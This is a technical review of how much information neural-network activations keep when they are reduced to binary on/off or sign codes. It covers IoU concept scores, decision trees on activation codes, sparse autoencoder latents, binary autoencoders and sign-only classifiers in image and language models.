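Here μ_c and σ_c come only from texts with that concept. In one Llama unit, activations near the middle of the range for science and technology came from articles about microprocessors, and those near the upper end came from technology articles with business content, such as subscription prices. A one-sided threshold can't isolate the middle of such a unit's range, but a tree can with two splits. The width of the range must also be chosen. When the researchers zeroed activations inside wider and wider ranges, damage to the target concept levelled off at about 2.4 to 2.7 standard deviations, while damage to other concepts kept growing.

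### How the quantile changes explanation scores

The threshold also affects how well a unit appears to match a named concept. A common score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (cases with the unit on and the concept present) / (cases with the unit on, the concept present, or both)

An ideal unit has a higher activation in every case with the concept than in any case without it. If a share q of cases counts as on and the concept is present in a share c, the unit's IoU is the smaller of q and c divided by the larger. With q = 0.005, the IoU is 1 if the concept is present in 0.5% of cases, but only 0.1 if it is present in 5%. Zhou and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. At this q, in a data set where every image has labels for the concept, even an ideal unit would fail this test for any concept that covers more than 12.5% of the image area.

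The choice of quantile can change a unit's label as well as its score. La Rosa and colleagues relabelled 100 units while raising the share of activations that counted as on from 0.5% to 50%. Colour labels became more common and object labels less common. They argue that region size alone can't explain the shift, because colours and objects cover similar areas, and conclude that units recognise different concepts at different activation levels. Some of the extra colour labels may be generic ones that untrained networks also produce.

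Oikarinen and colleagues compared scoring methods on neurons whose correct concept was known, mostly output neurons. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct pairs of neuron and concept above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Across ten settings, IoU averaged 0.814, while correlation, which uses the full activations and needs no threshold, averaged 0.877. For IoU, they chose the threshold quantile that worked best on 5% of the neurons and applied it to the rest, so the lower result is not due to an arbitrary quantile. They suggest that binary scores lose useful information and that no single quantile suits all neurons.

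One comparison fits the second explanation particularly well. On an image classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, so that one quantile can suit every output neuron, IoU scored only 0.001 below correlation. When the researchers added 400 neurons for broader classes, which are more common and vary in frequency, the gap grew to 0.064 (0.876 for IoU and 0.940 for correlation). This evidence is indirect, because the broader classes also add incorrect concepts that are close to the correct ones, and the researchers tuned the quantile instead of reporting scores across a range of values.

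## Accuracy lost when activations are made binary

A shallow tree on a hidden layer can be less accurate than the network for three reasons. It reduces each activation to a bit, so it discards the magnitudes. It uses a handful of units and leaves out the rest. And it combines the remaining bits through a short series of yes/no splits, while the network's output layer adds up weighted evidence from every unit. A single accuracy figure for the tree mixes all three, although a different comparison isolates each one:

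| Source of loss | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to one bit | activations become bits | the units and the type of classifier |
| Dropping units | all units become a few | the type of classifier, and whether it reads activations or bits |
| The form of the tree | a linear or more flexible classifier becomes a shallow tree | the units and their bits |

For the rounding comparison, a researcher can either feed the bits to the network's existing output layer or train a new classifier on them. The existing layer was trained on full activations, so its accuracy on bits shows how much this network depends on magnitudes. The new classifier's accuracy shows how well the bits predict the class.

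Take three units whose activations are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that an input belongs to class 2 when a₁ + a₂ + a₃ exceeds 1.5. A linear classifier on the activations is always right. If we round each activation at 0.5, the best remaining rule is a majority vote of the three bits. The vote is always right when the bits agree, which happens for a quarter of inputs, and right five times out of six when they split two to one. Its accuracy is therefore

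¼ × 1 + ¾ × 5/6 = 87.5%

and rounding costs 12.5 points. A tree with three levels can compute the majority vote exactly. A tree with two levels reads only two of the bits for any one input, and its accuracy is 70.8%, so its limited form costs another 16.7 points.

The accuracy lost at each step also depends on the order of the steps. If we drop two units first, accuracy falls by 29.2 points, and rounding afterwards doesn't reduce it further. With only unit 1 left, the best possible accuracy is 70.8% whether we use the full activation or the bit, because a single threshold at 0.5 is already the best use of that unit. If we round first, accuracy falls by 12.5 points, then by another 16.7 when we drop the two units. A claim that rounding loses no accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many units were left.

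### Trees on the on/off codes of image networks

Mouton and Davel measured the three losses together in an early direct test, *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022). They trained ReLU networks with up to ten hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of ten kinds of clothing). For each layer, they recorded which units had an output above zero on each of the 55,000 training images. They then built a table with one row per distinct on/off code, labelled each row with the most common class among the images that shared the code, and fitted a CART tree to the table with no depth limit or pruning.

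These are averages over three training runs for the ten-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer. The last column gives the results with a frequency cutoff of 1,000, which removes every code that fewer than 1,000 training images share.

| Layer | Distinct codes | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% | no codes left |
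| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% | no codes left |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% | 75.58% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% | 95.75% |

MNIST networks of this width had test accuracies between 97.82% and 98.19%, depending on their depth, so the tree at layer 10 lost a few tenths of a point at most. It had nine splits, the minimum for ten classes, so it used at most nine of the layer's 100 units and took one bit from each. The three losses combined are therefore close to zero in this layer.

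In layer 1, by contrast, almost every training image has its own code, so the tree could reach 100% training accuracy by memorising the codes. That took 4,682 splits, about 47 per unit, and the tree was much less accurate on new images. The network gets about 98% from the same layer's activations, but it has nine more layers to process them. We can't tell how much of the eight-point gap between the tree and the network comes from rounding the activations and how much from using a tree. Fitting a tree to the layer's full activations, or training a second network on its bits, would help separate the two effects.

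Codes that occur in more than one class give more direct evidence of what rounding loses, because if a 3 and a 5 have the same code, no classifier can tell them apart from the code alone. Mouton and Davel found no such codes in any layer of the MNIST networks with 100 units per layer. Networks with 20 units per layer had many in the early layers and few in the last ones. One code in the fifth layer of a ten-layer network belonged to 3,221 images of a 3 and four images of a 5. The network labelled every training image correctly, so its later layers must have used the size of the activations to separate those four images from the rest. In a similar case from Fashion-MNIST, one shirt shared a code with 2,189 pairs of trousers. In many of these cases the minority images looked unusual for their class, which suggests that the information lost in rounding mainly concerned atypical inputs.

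The frequency cutoff also lowers accuracy. At layer 4, only about ten codes remain after a cutoff of 1,000, and the tree has seven splits on average. A tree with seven splits has eight leaves, so it can output at most eight of the ten digits and misclassifies every image of the other two. Its accuracy therefore cannot be much above 80%, which explains most of the fall to 75.58%. At layer 10, the cutoff reduces the number of codes from 196 to 15 but leaves the tree at nine splits, so accuracy falls by two points and the tree gets no smaller. Accuracy probably falls because many units separate the 15 codes equally well, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing units that also work for rarer codes. A lower cutoff is more useful in middle layers. With a cutoff of 100, the tree at layer 4 shrinks from 33 splits to nine, and its accuracy drops from 97.77% to 94.79%.

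Results on Fashion-MNIST followed the same pattern. Trees on the first layer needed more than 8,000 splits, while those on the deeper layers came close to the networks' own accuracy of 88–89%.

Mouton and Davel infer from the similar accuracies that the trees "closely mimic" the network, but they did not measure fidelity, meaning how often the tree and the network agree. On MNIST, each is wrong on 2.2% of images, so they could disagree on up to 4.4%, and fidelity could be from 95.6% to 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, where each is wrong on about 12%, fidelity could be as low as 76%. The accuracies do support the claim that nine bits are enough to classify the digits.

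### Rounding without dropping any units

Passing every unit's binary value to the network's own output layer measures the accuracy lost to rounding alone, because no units are removed and the classifier stays the same. *CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did this with image networks whose weights and hidden activations were already binary. Replacing the 256 numbers in the last hidden layer with their signs caused no loss of accuracy. But the output layer applies a sign function to those numbers anyway, so this result was guaranteed and doesn't show how much accuracy an ordinary ReLU network would lose to rounding.

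The losses in *CRISP* came from the next step, in which Chan and colleagues tried to predict each bit from the pixels with logical rules. On photographs of house numbers, their best rules predicted 87.52% of the bits correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, the output layer reached 78.41% accuracy when given the predicted bits. Making activations binary can therefore preserve accuracy even when predicting the bits from the input loses a lot of it.

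*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (Asghari, Ram and Sinha, 2026), also published in October 2026, gives a more informative comparison. An expand-and-sparsify layer computes m weighted sums of d inputs, with m usually much larger than d, then keeps the k largest sums and sets the others to zero. The binary version replaces the k largest sums with ones. The paper compares both versions with an ordinary ReLU layer, which it calls dense because the number of active units has no limit, and with a binary form of that ReLU layer. Each model had one hidden layer and a linear readout. The comparison covered 73 classification tasks and 48 regression tasks. In the sparse layers, at most 10% of the units could be active for any one input.

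The table shows the median change when the binary version replaces the full one. For regression, the measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

| Layer width m | Sparse, accuracy | Dense, accuracy | Sparse, R² | Dense, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.00 points | 0.00 points | −0.030 | −0.068 |
| 16d | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.022 | −0.025 |
| 64d | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.011 | −0.024 |
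| 128d | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.010 | −0.021 |
| 256d | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.013 | −0.015 |

For sparse codes, rounding had almost no effect on classification. The median change was zero, and statistical tests support a median loss of less than 0.4 points at every width, although these medians could hide large effects in both directions. At the largest width, the binary version was better on 25 tasks, worse on 26 and about equal on 16. Rounding a dense layer did more harm when the layer was wide. At 256d, the binary version was worse on 43 tasks and better on 16. As a result, binary sparse codes were about half a point more accurate than binary dense codes at the two largest widths. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since the researchers chose k on validation data for the sparse layers and had no equivalent setting for the dense ones.

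Rounding activations to binary made regression less accurate at every width, in both sparse and dense layers. The difference from classification makes sense because all inputs with the same binary code get the same prediction, so the output moves in steps even where the target varies smoothly. Every such error counts in regression, but a classifier is still right as long as the correct class has the highest score. Classification results therefore don't show that on/off states preserve quantities such as age, price or distance.

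Two features of the design limit what the study implies for a tree on an existing network. First, Asghari and colleagues trained the binary layers as binary from the start, so the weights could adapt to the missing magnitudes, which they can't do when the activations of a finished network are rounded. Second, the layer's code is sparse for each input but can use many units across inputs. With 20 inputs and a width of 16d, the layer has 320 units. Up to 32 are on for any one input, but a different 32 can be on for the next, and the readout uses all 320. A tree with nine splits uses at most nine units across all inputs.

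Sparsity itself also reduced accuracy only slightly in this study, provided that the layer was wide enough. At widths of 2d and above, keeping at most 10% of the units active kept accuracy within 0.7 points of the ReLU layer's. Keeping only 1% active lowered accuracy by 2.4 points at 4d and 0.35 points at 256d. The researchers repeated the 10% test in a small image network and in small language models and again found little or no loss. But those deeper models kept the magnitudes of the active units, so these experiments measured the effect of sparsity and not of rounding.

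### Binarised latents in language models

In language models, the main evidence concerns the latents of sparse autoencoders, and the published results conflict. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that binarising latents maintained or improved performance on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety training. They ran three versions of Google's Gemma 2 model on each text and summed each latent's activations over all the tokens (words and word fragments). A latent counted as on if its sum exceeded 1. A logistic regression, a linear classifier, then took the on/off values of all the latents as input. There were between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, depending on the autoencoder.

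The scores here are macro F1, the average over classes of F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that are found). For toxic text in several languages, the binary latents scored 0.85–0.90 across different amounts of training data, against 0.80–0.85 for a probe on the model's ordinary activations. Another set of averages for the same task shows hardly any difference. At layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter model, the latents scored 0.794 and the ordinary activations 0.792.

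Even a clear lead over that probe would not show that rounding helps, because the two methods also differed in other ways. The probe read the activations at the last token only, while the latents were pooled from the whole text. The methods also differed in whether they used an autoencoder and in the number of inputs to the classifier. When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token before adding them up, binarising the result could make performance worse.

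Kantamneni and colleagues then tested binarisation on 60 data sets and found that it made probes on latents worse. They tried to stay close to the earlier design and used the same threshold of 1, but several differences remained:

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling over tokens | sum | maximum |
| Latents in the classifier | all | 128 |
| Measure | macro F1 | AUC |
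| Effect of binarising | same or better | worse |

AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It depends on the whole ranking of the examples, so losing fine distinctions between them can lower it even when the predicted labels stay the same.

The difference in pooling may matter more, because it changes which latents pass a threshold of 1. Suppose a latent has an activation of 0.4 on each of ten tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its sum is 4, so it is on under the first design, but its maximum is 0.4, so it is off under the second. Sums also grow with the length of the text, and binarizing them removes much of that irrelevant variation. Maximums vary less with length, so binarizing them mostly discards useful information. This would explain why binarizing helped in one study and hurt in the other, but neither study tested this explanation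 by changing only the pooling.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that stronger baselines removed much of the apparent advantage of latents. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the probe on latents won on 2.2% of data sets. It won on 19.6% when it could use the maximum over all tokens while the competing probe still read only the last one, and on 8.7% once the competing probe could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting. None of these comparisons involves rounding. The benefit of reading the whole text can therefore be mistaken for a benefit of the latents, and the same mistake could make binarised latents look better than they are.

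Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of adding latents without any rounding, which makes the loss from dropping units easier to isolate. Performance improved with more latents, both on average and on almost every individual data set, usually rising smoothly between 1 and 512 latents. The loss from using only a few latents depends on the task. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, while the best single latent for recognising questions about belief states reached only 0.638. The AUC of the "living room" latent fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French.

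Gallifant and colleagues report a less regular pattern for toxic text. In the instruction-tuned model, ten selected latents at layer 20 scored 0.74, while the full set scored 0.78. At layer 31, fifty latents scored 0.77 and the full set scored 0.75. They argue that the full set carries a stronger signal for this task and transfers better between languages, but they say the disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues needs further work.

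None of these experiments measures how much accuracy is lost by using a tree instead of a linear classifier. Mouton and Davel fitted only trees to their codes, while the studies of sparse codes and latents fitted only linear classifiers. Fitting both to the same few bits would take little compute and would show whether a shallow tree fails because the selected units carry too little information or because it cannot combine them well.

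### Units trained to be binary

Rounding is less of a problem if training has already pushed the activations towards two values. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, do this for the last layer of features in an image network. During training, each unit computes

a = σ(α₁ tanh(α₀x))

where x is the unit's weighted sum, σ is the sigmoid and tanh the hyperbolic tangent. With α₀ = 1.5 and α₁ = 14.7, a sum of 0.1 already gives an output of about 0.9, and a sum of −0.1 gives about 0.1. After training, an exact step from 0 to 1 replaces this curve, which changes little because few outputs are near the middle.

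A steep sigmoid would also give nearly binary outputs, but it is hard to train. Training adjusts weights according to the slope of the activation function. If a sigmoid is as steep at zero as the composite function, its slope shrinks like e^(−22|x|), so a unit with a large sum barely changes during training. The slope of the composite function shrinks only like e^(−3|x|). Park and colleagues report that their binary models predict about as well as standard image models, or better. This supports the idea that binary features can be sufficient for classification when a network learns them as such, but it doesn't show that the features of a standard network were already binary.

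The Binary Autoencoder applies the same idea to language models. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and train a separate autoencoder on its activations, as with an ordinary SAE, but each hidden unit of the autoencoder can only be 0 or 1. It turns a vector of activations h into bits and rebuilds h from them:

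z = step(hW_in), ĥ = zW_out + b

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖ + α_e Σᵢ (−pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) + α_c Σᵢ≠ⱼ |cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)|

averaged over a batch of inputs, where pᵢ is the share of the batch for which unit i is on. The first term is the rebuilding error, as in an ordinary SAE. The second is an entropy penalty, which is small for units that are almost always off, and the third penalises pairs of units that tend to switch on or off together. An ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty applies to each input separately, which still allows some latents to be on for a large share of all inputs. The entropy penalty discourages such latents, which are hard to name because the inputs that activate them have little in common.

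The table compares the Binary Autoencoder with a top-k SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents, on four layers of Llama 3.2-1B. A unit counts as active if it was among the most prominent for enough tokens. The score is the average share of new examples that a language model judged to fit a unit's description.

| Layer | Error, binary | Error, top-k | Active units, binary | Active units, top-k | Score, binary | Score, top-k |
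|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.370 | 0.450 |
| 11 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 14 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.324 | 0.389 |

The advantage of the binary method is that it produced many more active units than the top-k SAE in every layer except layer 5. But its average unit was harder to describe, and its rebuilt activations were somewhat less accurate. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower interpretability scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and they report that the scores become competitive once they remove some of the low-scoring units. Removing low scorers would raise the average for any method, so this is not strong evidence that the binary units are as easy to interpret as the SAE's.

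They also see no significant difference in information loss between the Binary Autoencoder and the alternatives. That fits the comparison with the top-k SAE better than the one with a standard ReLU SAE, whose error was about 0.0002 at layer 9 and 0.00003 at layer 14. The binary version's error was 30 times as large at layer 9 and more than 1,000 times as large at layer 14. The ReLU SAE did worse on other measures, with far fewer active units and lower description scores in both layers.

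Some of the additional units may result from rounding. A continuous property such as the amount of red in a colour doesn't fit into one bit, so the autoencoder has to use several units for different levels. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is why the number of active units rises from layer to layer. To test how much precision the single bits lose, they grouped bits into small binary numbers before rebuilding the activations. Two bits, for example, can encode the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At layer 11, going from one bit to two reduced the error from 0.0110 to 0.0077, and four bits reduced it to 0.0066. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 4,195 and then to 2,841, as one would expect if many of the single bits had been parts of the same continuous feature.

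In a storage test, Cho and colleagues kept only the positions of the bits that differed clearly from their usual state, which reduced 16,713 megabytes of activations to between 141 and 270 megabytes. The vectors rebuilt from these bits pointed in noticeably different directions from the originals. At layer 11, in the setting with the stronger penalties, the cosine similarity was 0.80, or an angle of about 37 degrees. Part of this distortion comes from leaving out the other bits. Neither the angle nor the rebuilding error measures accuracy, because an error's effect on the model's output depends on its direction as well as its size.

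## Why class predictions can survive without activation sizes

Göring and colleagues proposed a general reason why rounding activations often costs a classifier so little: in wide, deep image classifiers, the signs of the activations carry most of the information about the class. The networks in their study had trained with full activations and without any pressure to become binary. Each activation is written as a product:

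h = S × M

The sign S is +1 if h is positive and −1 otherwise, and the magnitude M is |h|. The signs of a layer's units together form its sign code. Because an output of 0 has sign −1, a ReLU unit's sign matches its on/off state under the zero rule. The study also covers tanh and two smooth relatives of ReLU, SiLU and GELU, which can output small negative values (down to about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU). For all four functions, S is +1 exactly when the weighted sum entering the unit is positive.

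### A classifier that sees only signs

The first test uses the sign code of the last hidden layer. To classify a new image, the researchers find the 15 training images whose codes differ from its code in the fewest positions, and take the most common class among them. This nearest-neighbour classifier does not use the activation magnitudes, the output layer's weights or the class scores.

Göring and colleagues compared the sign classifier with 540 trained networks, which covered three architectures, four activation functions, three data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), five training-set sizes and three random seeds. The architectures were plain feedforward networks, ResNets (convolutional networks in which skip connections add a block's input to its output) and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. All the networks were fairly wide and deep, and the sign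 classifier's accuracy stayed close to theirs.

A separate set of 353 networks, all with SiLU units and trained on CIFAR-10, varied in width and depth. The gap between the network's accuracy and the sign classifier's was large in narrow or shallow networks and fell below 3 percentage points once both width and depth were large enough. However, wider networks did not always have smaller gaps. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a network with eight layers of 1,024 units reached 82.6%, while the sign classifier reached only 77–78%. With layers a quarter as wide, the gap was less than two points.

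A small gap doesn't guarantee high fidelity, and the comparison changes the type of classifier as well as the features. Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, kept the type of classifier fixed. They estimated how often each unit is on for each class, then multiplied these probabilities across a layer as if the units were independent. A second classifier did the same with the full distribution of each unit's weighted sum. In the later layers of networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both classifiers were about as accurate as the network. The on/off version did much worse in narrow networks. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, a 2021 study, also ran nearest-neighbour and other simple classifiers on binary activation codes.

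Neural collapse doesn't explain why class predictions survive without activation sizes in these networks. In long training runs, the activations for each class can collapse towards a single point, and almost any summary of them would then identify the class. But Göring and colleagues found that in most of their networks trained on SVHN, the spread within classes was still larger than the spread between them. Assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most about 70% accuracy, against roughly 80% for the networks.

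### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

The signs could predict the class without the network depending on them, so Göring and colleagues also changed activations inside running networks. The first intervention corrupts signs:

1. Select each unit in every hidden layer with probability α.
2. Multiply the outputs of the selected units by −1, which leaves their magnitudes unchanged.
3. Let the next layer compute its activations from the altered ones, and repeat.

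The second corrupts magnitudes and protects the signs:

1. Run the network normally on an image and record the sign of every hidden unit.
2. Run it again on the same image. In each selected unit, replace the magnitude with the absolute value of a random draw from a standard bell curve, and attach the recorded sign.
3. In every other unit, keep the newly computed magnitude but restore the recorded sign.

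| Network | 20% of signs flipped | All magnitudes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all four functions | about 10% accuracy | 93–95% accuracy |
| Feedforward on SVHN, tanh | about 10% | loses about 2 points |
| Feedforward on SVHN, SiLU | about 10% | loses about 32 points |
| Feedforward on SVHN, GELU | about 10% | loses about 34 points |
| Feedforward on SVHN, ReLU | about 10% | loses about 36 points |

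With ten classes, guessing would give about 10%. The restored signs came from a run with the true magnitudes, so the contrast doesn't show that a network can run without magnitudes. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes a₁ − a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5. The result is 1.5, so the recorded sign is positive. If random magnitudes change the inputs to 0.4 and 1.1, the result is −0.7 and the sign would be negative. The intervention makes it positive again. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures what remains of the computation when the signs stay fixed, and does not measure whether the network could recover them.

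The phrase "every magnitude in every layer" also makes the second test sound harder than it is. In a feedforward network, the output layer takes input only from the last hidden layer. If that layer's signs are the recorded ones and its magnitudes are all random, changes to earlier layers in the second run can't affect the output. Replacing the magnitudes in every layer is therefore equivalent to replacing them in the last hidden layer alone. The same is true of a ResNet if the replacement includes the output of its last block, as the description implies.

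Flipped signs, by contrast, affect every later layer and cause further sign changes there. The two interventions distort a single layer by similar amounts. If activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, replacing all their magnitudes gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is about 2/π, or 0.64. Flipping 20% of the signs gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Much of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from errors that build up across layers only when signs are flipped. Flipping signs only in the last hidden layer would be a fairer comparison.

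Flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's output is also different from switching the unit on or off. It changes an output of 2 to −2, which a ReLU never produces, and leaves an output of 0 unchanged, so the test never turns an off unit on. The test shows that the network fails when the contributions of many active units are reversed, but a tree's on/off states distinguish 0 from a positive output.

The large losses in feedforward networks have a related cause. A ReLU unit that is off should output zero, but the published formula gives it a random negative value. The problem is milder for SiLU and GELU, whose negative outputs are normally small. Tanh is symmetric around zero and loses almost nothing. Göring and colleagues point out that the losses increase with the asymmetry between positive and negative outputs, which is largest for ReLU, then GELU, then SiLU. They credit skip connections for the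 smaller losses in ResNets. Another possible reason is that a ResNet averages each kernel over many positions before the output layer. If a kernel has 16 positions, anywhere from 0 to 16 of them can be positive, so the average still reflects how many are positive even when every magnitude is random.

### How width can make up for missing magnitudes

The mathematical argument starts from the score that the output layer gives to class c. With d units in the last hidden layer,

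f_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c

Let μⱼ(+1) be the average magnitude of unit j when its sign is positive, and μⱼ(−1) its average when the sign is negative. These averages are the best guesses of the magnitude from the sign alone, in the sense that they minimise the mean squared error. Adding and subtracting them splits the score exactly in two:

f_c = [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c] + [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ))]

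The first bracket is the sign-only score, which is the same for all inputs with the same code. The second is the residual, which depends on how far the magnitudes are from their averages. The difference between two classes' scores, called the margin, splits the same way.

Take four ReLU units with an average magnitude of 1 when on. Suppose that their output weights for "cat" minus those for "dog" are 1, 1, −1 and 1, with no constants. Two images have the same code, 1110:

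| Image | Activations | Sign-only margin | Residual | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.6, 1.7, 0 | 1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The sign-only score predicts "cat" for both images. The network labels the first image a cat but the second a dog, because the residual for the second outweighs the sign-only margin.

A wider layer can be built by repeating this group of four units, with the magnitudes of the on units varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each group adds 1 to the sign-only margin, so a layer of d units has a margin of d/4. The deviations can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. Their variances sum to ¾d × 0.5², so the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.43√d. The last column assumes that the residual follows a bell curve.

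| Units d | Sign-only margin | Typical residual | Ratio Z | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.73 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 64 | 16 | 3.46 | 4.6 | 2 in a million |

The margin grows in proportion to d and the residual in proportion to √d, so their ratio grows with √d. Göring and colleagues turn this into a theorem that needs no bell curve. The network and the sign-only classifier can disagree only if the residual is at least as large as the sign-only margin for some competing class. For one competitor, the probability of this is at most 1/Z². With C classes, there are C − 1 competitors, so

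share of disagreements ≤ (C − 1) × average of 1/Z²

where Z is the ratio for the competitor with the smallest one. This bound is always valid (apart from exact ties and infinite variances), but the growth with √d needs two more conditions. The deviations must not be so correlated that they stop cancelling, and the average contribution per unit must not shrink as the layer gets wider.

In trained networks, the growth is much slower. These are the approximate median ratios that Göring and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10:

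| Width | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | Tanh, 6 layers | Tanh, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 5 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Making the layers 64 times as wide should multiply the ratio by eight, but it only slightly more than doubled in six-layer SiLU networks and did not grow with tanh. The ratio also depends on depth, and with a single hidden layer it stayed below 0.23 even at a width of 4,096. For ten classes, the theorem guarantees less than 10% disagreement only if Z is at least about 9.5, so it is informative for the largest SiLU networks but gives no guarantee for tanh or for most of the others.

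Correlation between units is one likely reason for the slow growth. On SVHN, the average absolute correlation between the units' deviations was at most 0.10 at widths up to 256, but reached about 0.6 in some wider networks. Göring and colleagues explain that most units in those networks were effectively always on or always off. Such units give no information about the input, so a layer with 1,024 units may have far fewer than 1,024 useful bits.

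*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (2017) separately supports the argument from width by showing that replacing each entry of a high-dimensional vector with its sign roughly preserves the vector's direction. If the entries follow a bell-shaped distribution, the angle between the original vector and its sign vector is about 37 degrees, whereas two unrelated high-dimensional vectors are almost at right angles.

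The most direct evidence is the sign-only classifier's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network whose output weights it uses. On SVHN, the two agreed on less than 35% of test images when SiLU networks had one hidden layer, and on more than 90% when they had six layers with at least 64 units each. SiLU networks lose 32 points on the same data set when magnitudes are replaced with noise, so the kind of replacement matters a great deal. The output layer seems to depend much more on each unit's typical magnitude, a fixed number, than on its exact magnitude for each image. The labels on a tree's leaves can also take account of typical magnitudes.

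### Training that pushes codes apart

Göring and colleagues also asked whether networks need similar sign codes within a class in order to classify new images. They added a penalty to the training objective:

average over same-class pairs of (gᵢ · gⱼ)²

Here gᵢ is a smooth version of the on/off code of image i across all hidden layers, scaled to length 1. If two images each turn on 100 units and share 50 of them, the dot product is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.25 to the penalty. A pair adds zero only if the two images share no on units.

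On SVHN, a SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. On average, only 34% of the five training images with the most similar codes belonged to the same class. ReLU and GELU networks also lost much of their test accuracy, while tanh networks were partly robust. Among networks trained without the penalty, test accuracy tended to be higher when more of the five images with the most similar codes belonged to the same class (rank correlation 0.83).

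The researchers conclude that similar codes within a class are necessary for generalisation. The experiment supports a connection, but it can't separate the effect of signs from that of magnitudes. If two ReLU vectors have no on units in common, their dot product is zero whatever their magnitudes are. The penalty therefore also makes the full activations dissimilar, so a linear output layer can carry over little from one image to another. A control that pushed magnitudes apart while keeping the codes similar would be more informative.

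### Many weak signals or a few decisive units

Even if the signs of all the units are enough to predict the class, the signs of a few units may not be. The argument from width depends on adding up many units, each of which may carry little evidence. Suppose that 101 independent units each indicate the right one of two classes 60% of the time. A majority vote of all the units is right about 98% of the time, but a vote of nine is right only 73% of the time. A tree with three levels uses only three bits for any one input and can't do better than 65%. The full layer is then a good distributed binary code for the class, although no single unit is a good switch for it.

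A few on/off units are enough to predict the class if each is on for nearly every image of some classes and nearly none of the others. Davel and colleagues found this pattern in the later layers of their networks. They measured the effective number of on/off codes per class, which counts common codes more heavily than rare ones. This number fell from close to the number of test images per class (about 1,000) in the first two layers to close to 1 in the later layers of sufficiently wide and deep networks. When each class has practically one code, a few well-chosen units can tell the classes apart, which explains how Mouton and Davel's nine-split trees could nearly match their MNIST networks. Göring and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test can succeed whether a class has one code or many, so its success gives no reason to expect that a shallow tree will work.

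All of the evidence comes from small-scale image classification, and language models and regression are left to future work. The theorem works best for feedforward networks with SiLU, GELU or ReLU, but their predictions change on about a third of the images when noise replaces the magnitudes. ResNets and tanh networks do best in that test, although the theorem gives little assurance for them.

Results from language models are more mixed. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every number in the final hidden state with its sign and passed the result to the model's output layer. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with the full model's on 200 prompts per model.

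| Model | Numbers in the hidden state | Same top token | Full model's token in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 42% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 52% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 65% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 36.5% | 55.5% |

These scores are far above chance, since the models choose among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and shuffling the signs reduced the scores to zero. But three of the four models changed their top prediction on about half of the prompts or more, and the widest model did worst, so width alone does not make magnitudes unnecessary. This test is somewhat harsher than the sign-only score above because it sets every magnitude to 1 instead of using each unit's average. Magnitudes still help identify which signs to use, since keeping only the signs of the 800 numbers with the largest magnitudes raised agreement on the top token to between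 48.5% and 75.5%.

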